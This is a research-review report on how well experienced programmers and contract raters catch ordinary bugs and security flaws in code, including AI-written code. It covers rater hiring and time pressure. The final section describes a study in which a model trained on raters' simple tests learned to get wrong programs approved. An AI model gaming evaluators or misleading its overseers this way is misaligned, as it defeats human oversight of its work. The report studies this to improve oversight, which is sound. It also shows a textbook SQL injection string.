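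A tau of 0.24 means that the more experienced of two reviewers found more faults in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is a modest advantage. The height of a reviewer's screen predicted the number of faults found almost as well, with a tau of 0.20, and the difference between the two is too small to be meaningful in a sample of 50 people.

When Baum and colleagues looked for the combination of characteristics that best predicted how many faults a reviewer found, only review time remained. Every extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more fault found. Part of this link may run the other way, because people who find more faults need longer to write them down. But the result is consistent with the OpenAI finding that brief reviews were the contractors' main weakness.

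Almost everyone in the experiment was a professional, so it mostly compares mid-career programmers with those further on in their careers. Studies that include beginners find larger differences. *Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, by Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, summarises a 1985 experiment by Wiedenbeck that compared ten experts, who had about 11,000 hours of programming experience, with ten novices, who had about 200. On simple questions about code, including whether a line contained a syntax error, the experts were about 25% faster and made 40% fewer mistakes. In a 1979 study of professionals by Sheppard and colleagues, however, years of experience did not correlate with how well people modified a program or reconstructed one they had just studied.

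*Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review of experiments comparing students with professionals, explains this with the "laws of practice". A little experience helps a beginner a lot, and each further bit helps less. The review concludes that after several years, differences between individuals probably matter more than differences in experience. In one experiment it covers, professionals wrote no better code than students when both used a method new to them.

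The same review describes an experiment on ways of finding faults, in which code reading had an advantage that depended in some indirect way on professional experience. The professionals had mainly done functional testing (running a program to see whether it does what it should), so something they had learned at work evidently carried over to a task they had rarely practised. This is one of the better arguments for hiring people with some time in industry, even if their previous job involved little reviewing.

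Dieste and colleagues tested programmers on writing code instead of reviewing it, but they measured experience more carefully than most. They analysed 115 people from ten experiments at four companies and three universities. Each person programmed a small exercise and was scored on the share of automatic checks their code passed, counting only the parts they had seriously attempted. The table gives the estimated effect of each characteristic on that score with the others held constant.

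| Characteristic | Change in quality score, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more year of programming in industry | +1.1 | −1.0 to +3.1 |
| One more year in industry with the language used | +0.8 | −3.1 to +4.7 |
| One more year of programming at university | +3.6 | +1.2 to +6.0 |
| Computer science degree | +18.8 | +0.1 to +37.5 |
| Already used the editing software in the test | +18.5 | +1.0 to +36.0 |

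Years in industry made no clear difference to scores, and the raw averages show no clear trend either. Professionals with two to five years of programming experience averaged 61%, those with five to ten years 63%, and the 15 people with more than ten years 54%. The most experienced group also completed the least of the exercise, but 15 people are too few to support a conclusion.

A computer science degree did help, which is evidence for at least one credential. Nearly everyone without the degree worked in industry, so the estimate comes mainly from comparing professionals with and without one. The estimate is very uncertain, though, with an interval that runs from almost no advantage to a huge one. A degree that helps someone write a short exercise also may not help them find another programmer's mistake.

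A further analysis that allowed for sudden jumps suggests a threshold early in a career. Among people who worked from an ordinary description of the task, those with less than about seven months in industry scored 19%, and everyone else scored 56%. The software derived the cut-off from the same data, and only 17 people fell below it, so its exact value is unreliable. The result still fits the pattern of steep early gains.

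Other research on programming has had similar results. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) found no improvement in software quality with developers' years of experience, although experience did make some groups more productive. In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience* (2023), 37 people answered questions about programs while researchers tracked their eyes and brain activity. The usual measures of experience poorly predicted speed and correctness. The better participants read more selectively, skipping more of the code, looking at each spot for less time and going back less often.

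The strongest evidence that experience helps comes from real projects. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) reports that Kononenko and colleagues found fewer bugs in code reviewed by more experienced people. In a survey of developers on Mozilla's core project, nearly all agreed that a reviewer's experience affects the quality of a review. The bug finding concerns actual bugs in working software, which is an advantage over experiments with seeded faults. But the projects didn't assign reviewers at random, so the records could understate the effect of experience if teams send their riskiest changes to senior people, or overstate it if well-staffed projects also test more.

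An experienced reviewer on a long-running project has also spent years dealing with that project's code and its usual mistakes, which an equally experienced outsider has not. A vendor who hires the same reviewer to rate a chatbot's answers will get only part of the benefit of their experience.

These findings support recruiters asking for some professional experience, since an applicant with two years is probably a safer choice than one with none. The case for requiring five years instead of two, as some vendors do, is much weaker, especially if the stricter requirement leaves fewer applicants to test.

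### Recent practice

A programmer with ten years of professional experience may review code every day or may not have reviewed any for years. Baum and colleagues asked participants about their professional experience and their current review practice, and the two were only weakly correlated (tau = 0.14).

For delocalised faults, current practice at reviewing was a better predictor than years of experience. It stayed in the final statistical model, along with time, working memory and whether the reviewer took part under supervision at a company, but years of experience did not. There were only six such faults, so a repeat of the study could easily give a different result. Practice at programming had hardly any association with finding faults of either kind, which suggests that people get better at reviewing by reviewing, and that a good programmer who rarely reads other people's code may be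 a weaker reviewer than their CV would lead you to expect.

The experiment may even understate the value of practice. Ninety-two people submitted the short warm-up review but only 50 finished all three. Those who gave up had less review practice on average and had done worse in the warm-up. With many of the weakest reviewers gone, the remaining group varied less, which makes any characteristic look less important.

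Practice also varies in kind. Dieste and colleagues attribute the difference between university and industry to deliberate practice, which means working on increasingly difficult tasks in order to improve. Students do this for years because their courses require it. Much professional work is routine, and someone who has solved the same sort of problem for a decade may have stopped improving after the first year. This explanation is plausible, but Dieste and colleagues did not measure how anyone had practised. Students may also have done well because the exercises resembled their coursework.

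Of the vendors' requirements, micro1's demand for experience as a lead reviewer or maintainer comes closest to matching this evidence, but an applicant could meet it with reviews from long ago. The vendor could also easily ask how many reviews the applicant did last month.

### Knowing the library, the tools and the codebase

Vendors ask about knowledge of a programming language more often than any other form of expertise, but it made little difference in these experiments. Java experience had almost no association with the number of faults people found in Java code. Dieste and colleagues likewise found no clear effect of years of experience with the programming language. A competent programmer can read most mainstream languages and doesn't need to know their finer points to spot a reversed pair of arguments.

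Familiarity with the specific library or tool seems to matter more than general experience. The contractors at OpenAI had Python experience but still missed bugs because they didn't know the library. In the experiments by Dieste and colleagues, people who had used the editing software before scored 18.5 points higher than those who hadn't, far more than a few extra years in industry would add. Some of that advantage must come from not wasting time on unfamiliar menus. Even a well-qualified rater has the same handicap when first using a vendor's platform.

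Memory experiments give a reason why specific knowledge matters. In a 1981 experiment by McKeithen and colleagues, described by Dieste and colleagues, programmers studied a 31-line program for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered. Experts recalled about three times as many lines as novices, but most of that advantage disappeared when the lines were scrambled. The experts did better because they recognised familiar arrangements of code and could remember each as a single unit, not because they had better memories in general. A reviewer who knows a library well can presumably do something similar, and notice that a call looks wrong before working out why.

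The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with the codebase helps reviewers. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience* summarises a study of how useful developers found review comments. The reviewer's earlier coding experience had the largest positive effect on usefulness, while having written or reviewed the same file before had no significant association with it. However, developers also value advice on style and design, so a useful comment doesn't necessarily identify a bug. A reviewer can also know a project well without having worked on a particular file.

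How much codebase knowledge a contract rater needs depends on the task. There is no codebase to know when a chatbot has written one new function, but when a coding agent has changed a large existing project, a fault may lie in how the change interacts with a file the agent never opened. The OpenAI study used short code, and McAleese and colleagues warn that it did not involve multiple files or a project to search, so their results do not cover this case. The results from jEdit suggest that reviewing such changes will be harder. Reviewers found 59% of the faults in a change of 31 lines but only 35% in the two changes of over 200 lines. When the fault was two arguments in the wrong order, they caught it 76% of the time in the small change and 36% of the time in one example from a large change that they reviewed first.

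Working memory may matter more for delocalised faults, because a reviewer has to keep one file in mind while reading another. It was as strongly associated with finding these faults as professional experience was, but had almost no association with finding ordinary faults. Baum and colleagues suggest that teams could send changes with many connected parts to reviewers with better working memory, which takes about ten minutes to test, though they note that people with average scores still found plenty of faults.

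### Experiments with AI-written code in 2026

More recent experiments include AI in the review itself, but they address other questions. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) studied students who used an AI assistant for programming tasks in class. The researchers planted small, realistic bugs in some of the assistant's code and compared how students responded to these and to the AI's own bugs. They collected 2,636 work sessions and 6,071 follow-ups to buggy answers.

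The participants were all students, so the study can't settle whether professionals would do better. But its comparison of natural and planted bugs addresses a weakness of the OpenAI study. McAleese and colleagues admit that the bugs their contractors inserted were quite different from those that models make. If experienced raters have learned to recognise typical human slips, they may do well on planted bugs but lose some of that advantage on a model's mistakes, which can appear in fluent, well-commented code. A test with both kinds of bug would show whether this happens.

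*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) varied the stated seniority of the code's author, not the seniority of the reviewer. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three with seeded bugs and one without. Randomly assigned labels described the author as a "Level 1" or "Principal" engineer who had or had not used AI. The seniority label biased the reviewers' ratings, but the AI label did not. Only the piece without bugs was AI-generated, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people find bugs in AI-written code.

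The result still matters for vendors that have senior raters check junior raters' work. If checkers can see a rater's rank or employer, they may mark the same critique differently depending on who wrote it. A vendor comparing these marks could then find that raters with impressive CVs do better, partly because the checkers knew their credentials. Hiding names and ranks would remove this problem.

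## Do experienced developers catch insecure code?

Years of experience poorly predict whether a developer will notice a security flaw. Being asked to look for one matters more, and having seen that kind of flaw before probably does too. Security specialists may well do better than other developers, but there is little direct evidence of this, and many people who claim security experience are not specialists.

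Security flaws are harder to notice than most bugs because insecure code, like the "/safedir" function, usually works until somebody attacks it. Even the Amazon developers, who were good at picking the correct one of two programs, scored only 59.7% on security.

### Thirty hired reviewers

In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues ran the experiment closest to contract rating. They hired 30 developers to review by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three types. SQL injection lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. Cross-site request forgery makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended, such as a password change.

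None of the 30 reviewers found all seven security flaws. The more experienced reviewers were not reliably more accurate and did not reliably find more flaws. With only 30 people, the study could have detected only a fairly strong link between experience and performance, so experience may still have helped a little. But a buyer who pays extra for long experience would expect it to give hired reviewers a clear advantage in checking a small program for security flaws.

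Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also reported more that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in critiques. A vendor that ranks raters only by the real flaws they find would promote some people mainly because they report more problems, real or not.

Edmundson and colleagues also warned that manual review could be expensive, because finding one vulnerability may take several reviewers. If so, a client might do better with three ordinary reviewers than one very senior one, provided the three don't all miss the same vulnerabilities.

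### A famous flaw and an obscure one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied why developers miss flaws that are easy to fix. They asked 146 volunteers to review a change of about 140 lines to a Java program that manages employees' holidays. Of these volunteers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The volunteers did not know the study was about security.

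There were two versions of the change, and each volunteer received one at random. Both trusted whatever the user typed. The first version, which went to 80 people, contained an SQL injection. In simplified form, it looked like this:

```java
String query = "SELECT * FROM staff WHERE id = '" + id + "'";
```

The program pastes the user's text straight into the database query. Typing `' OR '1'='1` instead of an employee number makes the condition true for every row, so the query matches every employee. Many textbooks use this kind of example.

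The other 66 people received a version with a missing check on a number:

```java
double holidayCost(int days, int level) {
    return days * dailyPrice(level) * 10;
}
```

This function calculates the charge when employees buy extra days off. It accepts negative numbers, so an employee could buy minus five days and the company would owe them money. In principle, the fix is the same as for the SQL injection, which is to check the input before using it. But this function doesn't bring a textbook attack to mind, so a reviewer has to work out how someone could abuse it.

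After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without giving its type, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found in the first review | Found only after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| No check for a negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

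In the first review, reviewers were about three times as likely to find the SQL injection, a famous flaw, as the negative number, an obscure one. The warning also helped much more with the SQL injection. Of the 28 people who had missed it, 13 found it on a second look, compared with 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. The other 60 people never found the flaw in the code they reviewed, even though they knew there was one.

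A reviewer can therefore miss a flaw for two reasons. Some reviewers know the flaw but are thinking about something else, and they find it once reminded. One explained, "in the second review I was actively looking for security flaws." Others look for a vulnerability and still don't recognise it. Seven of those who never found the SQL injection blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

Each version also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 people found. Those who found it were not significantly more likely to find the vulnerability. This suggests that a vendor's hiring test made up of ordinary bugs may not identify good security reviewers. Eight of those who missed the negative number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

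Braz and colleagues then examined which of about two dozen characteristics were associated with finding the vulnerability in the first review. Neither years as a professional developer nor years of Java experience made a significant difference. People who reviewed code more often were more likely to find the vulnerability, as were those who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Each step up the scale of review frequency, such as from weekly to daily, was associated with about 2.6 times the odds of finding it.

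This agrees with Baum and colleagues' finding that, for faults spread over two parts of a program, current review practice was a better predictor than years of professional experience. But that finding is weaker support than it looks, because when researchers test two dozen characteristics, about one will pass the usual significance threshold by luck, and review frequency made no significant difference in the follow-up experiment a year later.

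Braz and colleagues found mixed evidence that reviewers with security knowledge are more likely to catch flaws. When the researchers tested each characteristic separately, people who reviewed the SQL injection were more likely to find it if they had taken a security course, knew about vulnerabilities or kept up with security news. None of these links was significant in the analysis that combined all the characteristics and both flaws. People who take security courses probably also think about security more when they write code, so it is hard to know how much the course itself helped.

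### Asking reviewers to look for security flaws

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues changed the instructions in the follow-up experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022). They had 150 volunteers review 160 lines of Java that registered new users for a web service. The code had two security flaws. After a database error, it wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file, where other people might read them. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data that attackers can now defeat quickly.

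One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security and received a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same information and a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, and the other had only the seven that were relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leaked password | Found the weak scrambling method |
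|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security flaws | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a seven-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |
| All three groups with the instruction | 117 | 54 (46%) | 73 (62%) |

A short instruction raised the detection rate from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, and the checklists added no clear further benefit. Braz and colleagues report an eightfold increase, which is in the odds of detection (successes divided by failures), although they describe it as an increase in probability. Each person had two chances to find a flaw. The 33 people without the instruction succeeded 8 times and failed 58 times, so their odds were 0.14. The 117 people with the instruction succeeded 127 times and failed 107 times, so their odds were 1.19, which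 is between eight and nine times as high.

Years of professional experience again had no significant effect on finding either flaw, though the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the leaked password, each step up the experience scale was estimated to make almost no difference, but the 95% interval ran from about 32% lower odds of finding it to about 42% higher. The effect of the instruction was large enough to detect even with a comparison group of 33.

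A similar difference appears when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe work by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students built a system that stored passwords. None of the 20 students whose instructions didn't mention security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 whose instructions asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

Freelance developers, who are closer to contract raters than students are, also tend to need a reminder to consider security. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelancers to review short pieces of password-storage code and reminded half of them about security. The freelancers said they felt responsible for security, but their reviews did not focus on it, and almost half wanted to release the insecure code. The reminder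 significantly raised their awareness of security.

*Influences of developers' perspectives on their engagement with security in code* (Rauf, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports a somewhat more encouraging result from 124 freelancers on the job sites Upwork and Freelancer. The freelancers read two pieces of Python code and answered open questions about what the code did, what they noticed and how they would improve it. 44% brought up security without being prompted. Only 31% said anything useful about the two deliberate vulnerabilities, but the figure rose to 56% when Rauf and colleagues also counted useful comments on six other weaknesses in the code.

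The gap between 31% and 56% matters for anyone who measures raters with seeded bugs. A rater can miss the planted flaw but report a real one that the test's designer had not noticed. If the vendor's scoring accepts only the planted flaw, this rater gets the same score as one who found nothing.

Some of the freelancers also recommended safer code for reasons unrelated to safety. Among those who suggested a ready-made component, such as the login system built into a popular web framework, 64% gave reasons like cleaner code or saved time. Such a rater might well choose the secure answer when comparing two, which would produce a correct preference label, but would leave the vulnerability out of a written critique, so the model would learn nothing about it.

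Many rating tasks don't obviously ask raters to consider security, though vendors could ask every rater to do so at almost no cost. NVIDIA's instructions for its preference data, for example, drew raters' attention to comments and coding style. A senior engineer who follows such instructions may spend the review on readability, like the volunteer in the 2022 experiment who admitted to "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security."

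### What ordinary work teaches about security

Experience can make developers better at security review only if their work gives them practice at it, and many get little. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 practitioners, of whom 84% had at least three years of professional experience and 62% reviewed code at least several times a week. When asked what they looked for in a review, nine mentioned security. After the survey brought up security, 111 said they always considered it.

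Both answers may be sincere, since a developer can believe that security is part of every review and still rarely think of it while reading a change to a holiday calculator. The nine unprompted answers are probably closer to everyday practice, because the later questions about security encouraged people to give the respectable answer.

Most of these developers worked for companies or projects that expected them to ensure security, but two-thirds said their company provided no security training. Lack of training and knowledge was the difficulty they mentioned most often, and 122 said nobody acknowledged them for doing secure reviews. A developer can spend ten years in such a job and learn a lot about readable code without learning much about how attackers think.

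Developers also get slower feedback on security flaws than on ordinary bugs. A developer who approves a function that crashes will usually hear about it within days, but one who approves a function that leaks passwords may never hear about it, either because no attacker finds the leak or because the attack happens years later, when someone else is responsible for the code. This makes it hard to learn from mistakes and may be one reason experience helps so little with security.

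AI assistants have made this gap more important. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched engineers complete security-related coding tasks with Google's Gemini. None of the engineers they watched asked for security in their first request to the assistant, even those who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. Developers who once thought about security while writing code now tend to leave it for the review, when they are also under time pressure.

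Bappy and colleagues divided the engineers into those who learned their trade before AI assistants, those who adopted them in mid-career and those who had always used them. An engineer's group did not reliably predict how well they handled security. With only 15 people, the study could not have detected a moderate difference, but it does show that engineers who know about a danger do not always act on it.

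### Security experience on a CV

Some raters' CVs mention security courses, certificates or projects, which would make selection easier if they identified raters who are good at security. The largest recent test of whether they do had developers write code instead of reviewing it. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) paid 159 developers on Upwork $60 each to build part of a small website where users register, log in and save links. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security.

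Jost and colleagues checked the 138 working solutions for five kinds of weakness and gave a point for each one the developer had avoided. The average score was about two out of five. General programming experience helped a little. Its correlation with the score was 0.2, so it accounted for about 4% of the variation. About five more years of experience went with 23% higher odds of avoiding a weakness, according to the paper's results table, although its text also gives 43%.

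Security experience did not help. The 82 developers with security experience averaged 1.95 points and the 56 without it averaged 2.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among those who worked without AI, the averages were nearly equal, at 1.81 and 1.80. The gap came mostly from the group with the paid version of Gemini, where those without security experience did better. Jost and colleagues suggest that developers who felt confident about security may have been less careful, while some of the others relied more directly on the AI's suggestions.

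This result doesn't show whether specialists do better than other developers, because the study counted anyone who had taken a course, built a security feature or worked on security in their spare time as having "security experience". Of the 159 developers, only ten had worked at a security company, four had a security certificate and three had a security degree. The study therefore tested a claim that many applicants can make on a CV, and found that it was no use for this task.

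General experience helped these developers slightly and security experience didn't help them, but they only wrote code, so both results might also be different for reviewers.

Rauf and colleagues also asked their freelancers whether they knew the OWASP list, a widely used catalogue of the most serious risks in web applications. The 66 who said yes did not do significantly better in the reviews than the 58 who said no. Nine of the 66 appeared to have copied their description of the list from the internet, and some who said no later mentioned vulnerabilities that are on it. A vendor that only asks applicants whether they know about security will get answers about as unreliable as these.

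In the Gemini study, the kind of weakness mattered far more than the developer's background. Of the working solutions written without AI, 21% were open to SQL injection and 40% stored passwords insecurely, but 79% were open to cross-site scripting, 83% failed to check input properly and 96% were open to cross-site request forgery. As in the 2021 review experiment, developers dealt well with the best-known flaw but badly with lesser-known ones. A rater who passes a test on SQL injection may therefore still miss a cross-site request forgery weakness.

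### Specialists, and people who have met the flaw before

Two security engineers reviewed the code for the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues before the volunteers saw it. One had five years of professional security experience and the other had two. Braz and colleagues asked them to read the code before the 22-item checklist and did not tell them what the flaws were. Both engineers found both flaws.

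This is the most direct evidence in favour of specialists, but it is weaker than it seems. Of the 150 volunteers, 55 found the leaked password, 80 found the weak scrambling method and 92 found at least one, so 43 found both. All 43 had been told to look for security flaws, so 37% of the volunteers given that instruction did as well as the two engineers. If the engineers had been no better than the volunteers given that instruction, the chance that both engineers would find both flaws would still have been about one in seven.

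In a study published in 2018, Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers, who look for security flaws with permission. The two groups worked in similar ways but got different results, largely because their different experience had taught them different things about security. The interviews describe how people work and don't measure what they find, but they fit the idea that specialists succeed more through specific knowledge than through a special method.

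The comments from the 2022 volunteers show how specific this knowledge can be. Of the 33 who were not prompted about security, only one noticed that the program wrote passwords to a log. That person worked at a bank that warns its staff about sensitive data, such as card numbers, in logs. Another volunteer, who had a checklist but did not need it, had once held a job that included preventing this mistake.

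Knowledge of the particular flaw mattered even more for MD5. A reviewer who doesn't know that MD5 is obsolete and unsafe can look for security flaws and still see nothing wrong with it. Most of the volunteers who recognised the flaw said they already knew about it. Among those who missed it, lack of knowledge or experience was the most common explanation, both with and without the instruction.

People who recognise a flaw will naturally say they knew about it, so their explanations of their own success are not always reliable. Other answers gave these explanations some support. When Braz and colleagues tested these characteristics one at a time, volunteers who had dealt with security incidents, or whose job included looking for vulnerabilities, were more likely to spot the MD5 problem. These links were also no longer significant in the combined analysis. The only link that remained significant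 was between considering vulnerabilities while coding and spotting the leaked password.

General seniority has the weakest support of the three kinds of expertise. Security training has slightly more, mainly from the SQL injection results, but a mention of training on a CV is not enough. Exposure to the same kind of flaw has the best support, though much of that evidence is self-reported. An engineer with two years in web security may be a better choice for reviewing a login page than a principal engineer with 20 years in graphics. The web specialist might still be the wrong choice for a program that manages memory manually.

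Specialists may also prefer different code from other raters. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 93 people chose among AI-written fixes for vulnerabilities and explained their choices. Those with little Java experience favoured fixes that repaired several flaws at once or added security features. Those with more security experience preferred fixes that followed good coding practice or checked for danger in several layers. The study compared preferences, not accuracy, so the specialists' choices were not necessarily better. But a vendor that replaced generalists with specialists could change the preference labels, and therefore which code the reward model scores highly, even if both groups recognised the same flaws.

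### Volunteers, short programs and real projects

Both large experiments by Braz and colleagues relied on volunteers, many of whom dropped out. Of the 522 people who opened the 2022 experiment, 357 left before the end. The researchers gave $5 to charity for each valid review but did not pay the reviewers. The results may be too optimistic if those who finished were unusually interested in code review, or too pessimistic if they tried less hard than people whose next contract depends on their work. Neither problem much affects the comparison between instructions, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

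These volunteers provide less reliable evidence about the value of experience. Researchers can't randomly assign experience, so experienced and inexperienced volunteers may differ in other ways. A senior developer with little spare time might skim an unpaid review that a keen junior reads line by line. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, time spent was the best predictor of faults found, which suggests that skimming could hide a real advantage of experience.

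Every program in the two experiments contained at least one vulnerability, so the researchers could measure how many people found the flaws but not how many would have objected to safe code. An instruction to look for security flaws might make reviewers more suspicious of everything. The link between real and false reports among the 30 hired reviewers makes this a serious possibility. Vendors would be wise to test such an instruction on safe programs and count the false alarms before adopting it.

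The code was also short, and a reviewer could see everything needed to recognise the flaw, which is often not true of real changes. Respondents to Braz and Bacchelli's survey found it hard to spot interactions between parts of a program that could have security implications, and to check third-party libraries whose code was not in front of them. Experience with large systems might help more in these cases than with a single page of Java, but the experiments with short programs cannot show whether it does.

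Field studies avoid this problem, and they give the best reason to be cautious about dismissing experience. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared code reviews that had caught security defects in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, with reviews that had missed them. According to *SeRe* (2026), which presents a data set of security-related reviews, the factors that influenced detection included the reviewer's experience, the time spent and the complexity of the code. Like the earlier results from real projects, this doesn't establish that a senior outsider would do well. Experienced reviewers on a busy project may also have more reviews waiting and be more tired, and *SeRe* mentions fatigue as a risk.

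*SeRe* summarises other field results that fit the experiments better. Only about 1% of review comments in the Chromium project concerned security. In another study, reviewers frequently flagged race conditions and resource leaks (failures to release memory or files after use) but often missed cross-site scripting and SQL injection. Race conditions and leaks also cause crashes and slow programs, so developers run into them in ordinary work. The misses on SQL injection are more surprising, because most of the volunteers found it. Perhaps it is easier to see in a short exercise than in a large change.

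Thompson and Wagner, whose study is also summarised in *SeRe*, analysed 3,126 open-source projects and found far fewer vulnerabilities where reviews were thorough, but the number of reviewers made little difference. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that several reviewers are needed to find a flaw. Extra reviewers may add little because they mostly miss the same flaws, as the Amazon developers who voted in threes did.

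## What goes wrong when skilled raters work against the clock?

Raters in a hurry tend to run a few simple tests and look for mistakes they already know. These checks catch many ordinary bugs, but a program can pass them and still be wrong. Expertise should help a rater choose better tests, but the main experiment on the problem did not compare experts with beginners. Mild time pressure may do little harm, since people in some experiments worked faster without doing measurably worse.

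### How the job creates time pressure

Many raters lose money if they take too long over a program. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates that also runs AI training projects, pays raters for their time on each task only up to a cap. They can spread the work over several days, but they must still submit the task and make any required revisions after the paid time runs out.

Handshake bases its caps on the average time that similar tasks need, which penalises careful work on the hardest tasks. Suppose nine programs take half an hour each to review, and a tenth, with a subtle flaw, takes two hours. The average is 39 minutes. If that is the cap, a rater who reviews all ten properly works for six and a half hours but earns nothing for 81 of the minutes spent on the tenth program.

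Other platforms pay by the task. Mindrift pays a set rate for each approved task, however long it takes. Quick tasks can make up for slow ones, but every extra minute of checking lowers the rater's hourly earnings. A rater who suspects a flaw has to decide whether confirming it is worth 20 unpaid minutes. Some platforms also have deadlines. Outlier mentions time limits on tasks. On Kaya Tasks, which handles general annotation rather than code, a worker who runs out of time gets no pay and the task goes to somebody else (*What is an expired task?*).

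Time targets can also shrink during a project. In *You Could Be Next* (2026), a Verge feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, Josh Dzieza explains that an AI developer buys a batch of data, sees how it affects the model and returns with slightly different instructions. If the new tasks take longer, the vendor's original price is too low, so the vendor cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. Nearly all the workers said that demands grew while time allowances and pay fell.

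At Mercor, software tracked one worker's time to the second and prompted him to confirm he was working if he didn't type for a few minutes. This suits code review poorly, because someone tracing a value through a long file may go much longer without typing. The worker saw colleagues admit in a group chat that they had exceeded the time target on a hard task, and they were gone by the next day. He started switching the software off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he went over the target.

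This unpaid work also makes a vendor's time records unreliable. If raters hide their overruns, the recorded average falls below the real one, and any cap based on it will be too short for raters who report their time honestly.

Projects often end without notice, which gives raters a reason to do as many tasks as they can while the work lasts. In a first-person account featured by Longreads (2026), one worker lost seven jobs on four platforms between February and April 2026. Each time, the task page and group chat disappeared without explanation. Workers on another Mercor project told Dzieza that they dropped everything when new tasks arrived and raced one another until none were left. Mercor responded that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change.

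AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). More than half of those whose tasks came with an estimated time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey spread through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer.

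Coders may have more time than these workers. The survey covered many kinds of data work, most of it paid much less than expert coding work, and none of the workers Dzieza quotes was a coder. OpenAI's contractors spent about 50 minutes on each critique in 2024, so some expert work is fairly unhurried.

### Ten programmers with ten minutes per program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what programmers miss under a time limit. They recruited ten computer science or electronic engineering students experienced in Python. The students read a difficult programming problem and a model's solution, then had ten minutes to decide whether the solution was correct. They could write tests and run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

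In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. They did not try large numbers or complicated text, for example. To imitate these checks, Wen and colleagues then trained the model by rewarding it whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, meaning the two it had passed most often before this training. They used the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, to judge whether a program was really correct.

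The students then judged programs from both versions of the model without knowing which version had written them.

| Measure | Before the training | After the training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The false approval rates are directly comparable because they come from problems that both versions of the model got wrong. After the training, students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, although the share of correct programs barely changed. They also wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correctness, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

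The payment scheme encouraged students to sound certain. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if it was right and $1 if it was wrong. A verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. A student who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for claiming 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as true probabilities. A vendor that paid raters this way would learn little about which verdicts to recheck.

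The study did not vary expertise or time, so it can't show whether experienced engineers would have resisted the misleading programs or whether the ten-minute limit caused the mistakes. After the training, the students used more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so many probably ran out of time, but nobody had 20 minutes for comparison. The study also had only ten students. Nine of them made more mistakes after the training, but the overall increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

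A more serious objection concerns how Wen and colleagues trained their models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task properly. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training a model to win human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people.

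The objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it matters less for what the study shows about raters. However the programs were produced, people with good Python skills and a financial incentive to be right accepted almost half of the trained model's incorrect programs.

### Why quick tests and familiar mistakes fail together

The students mainly used two shortcuts: running a few simple tests and searching for code that often breaks on unusual input, such as a line that might read past the end of a list. Both work well on carelessly written programs. Before the training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, some passed all of a student's three to five tests.

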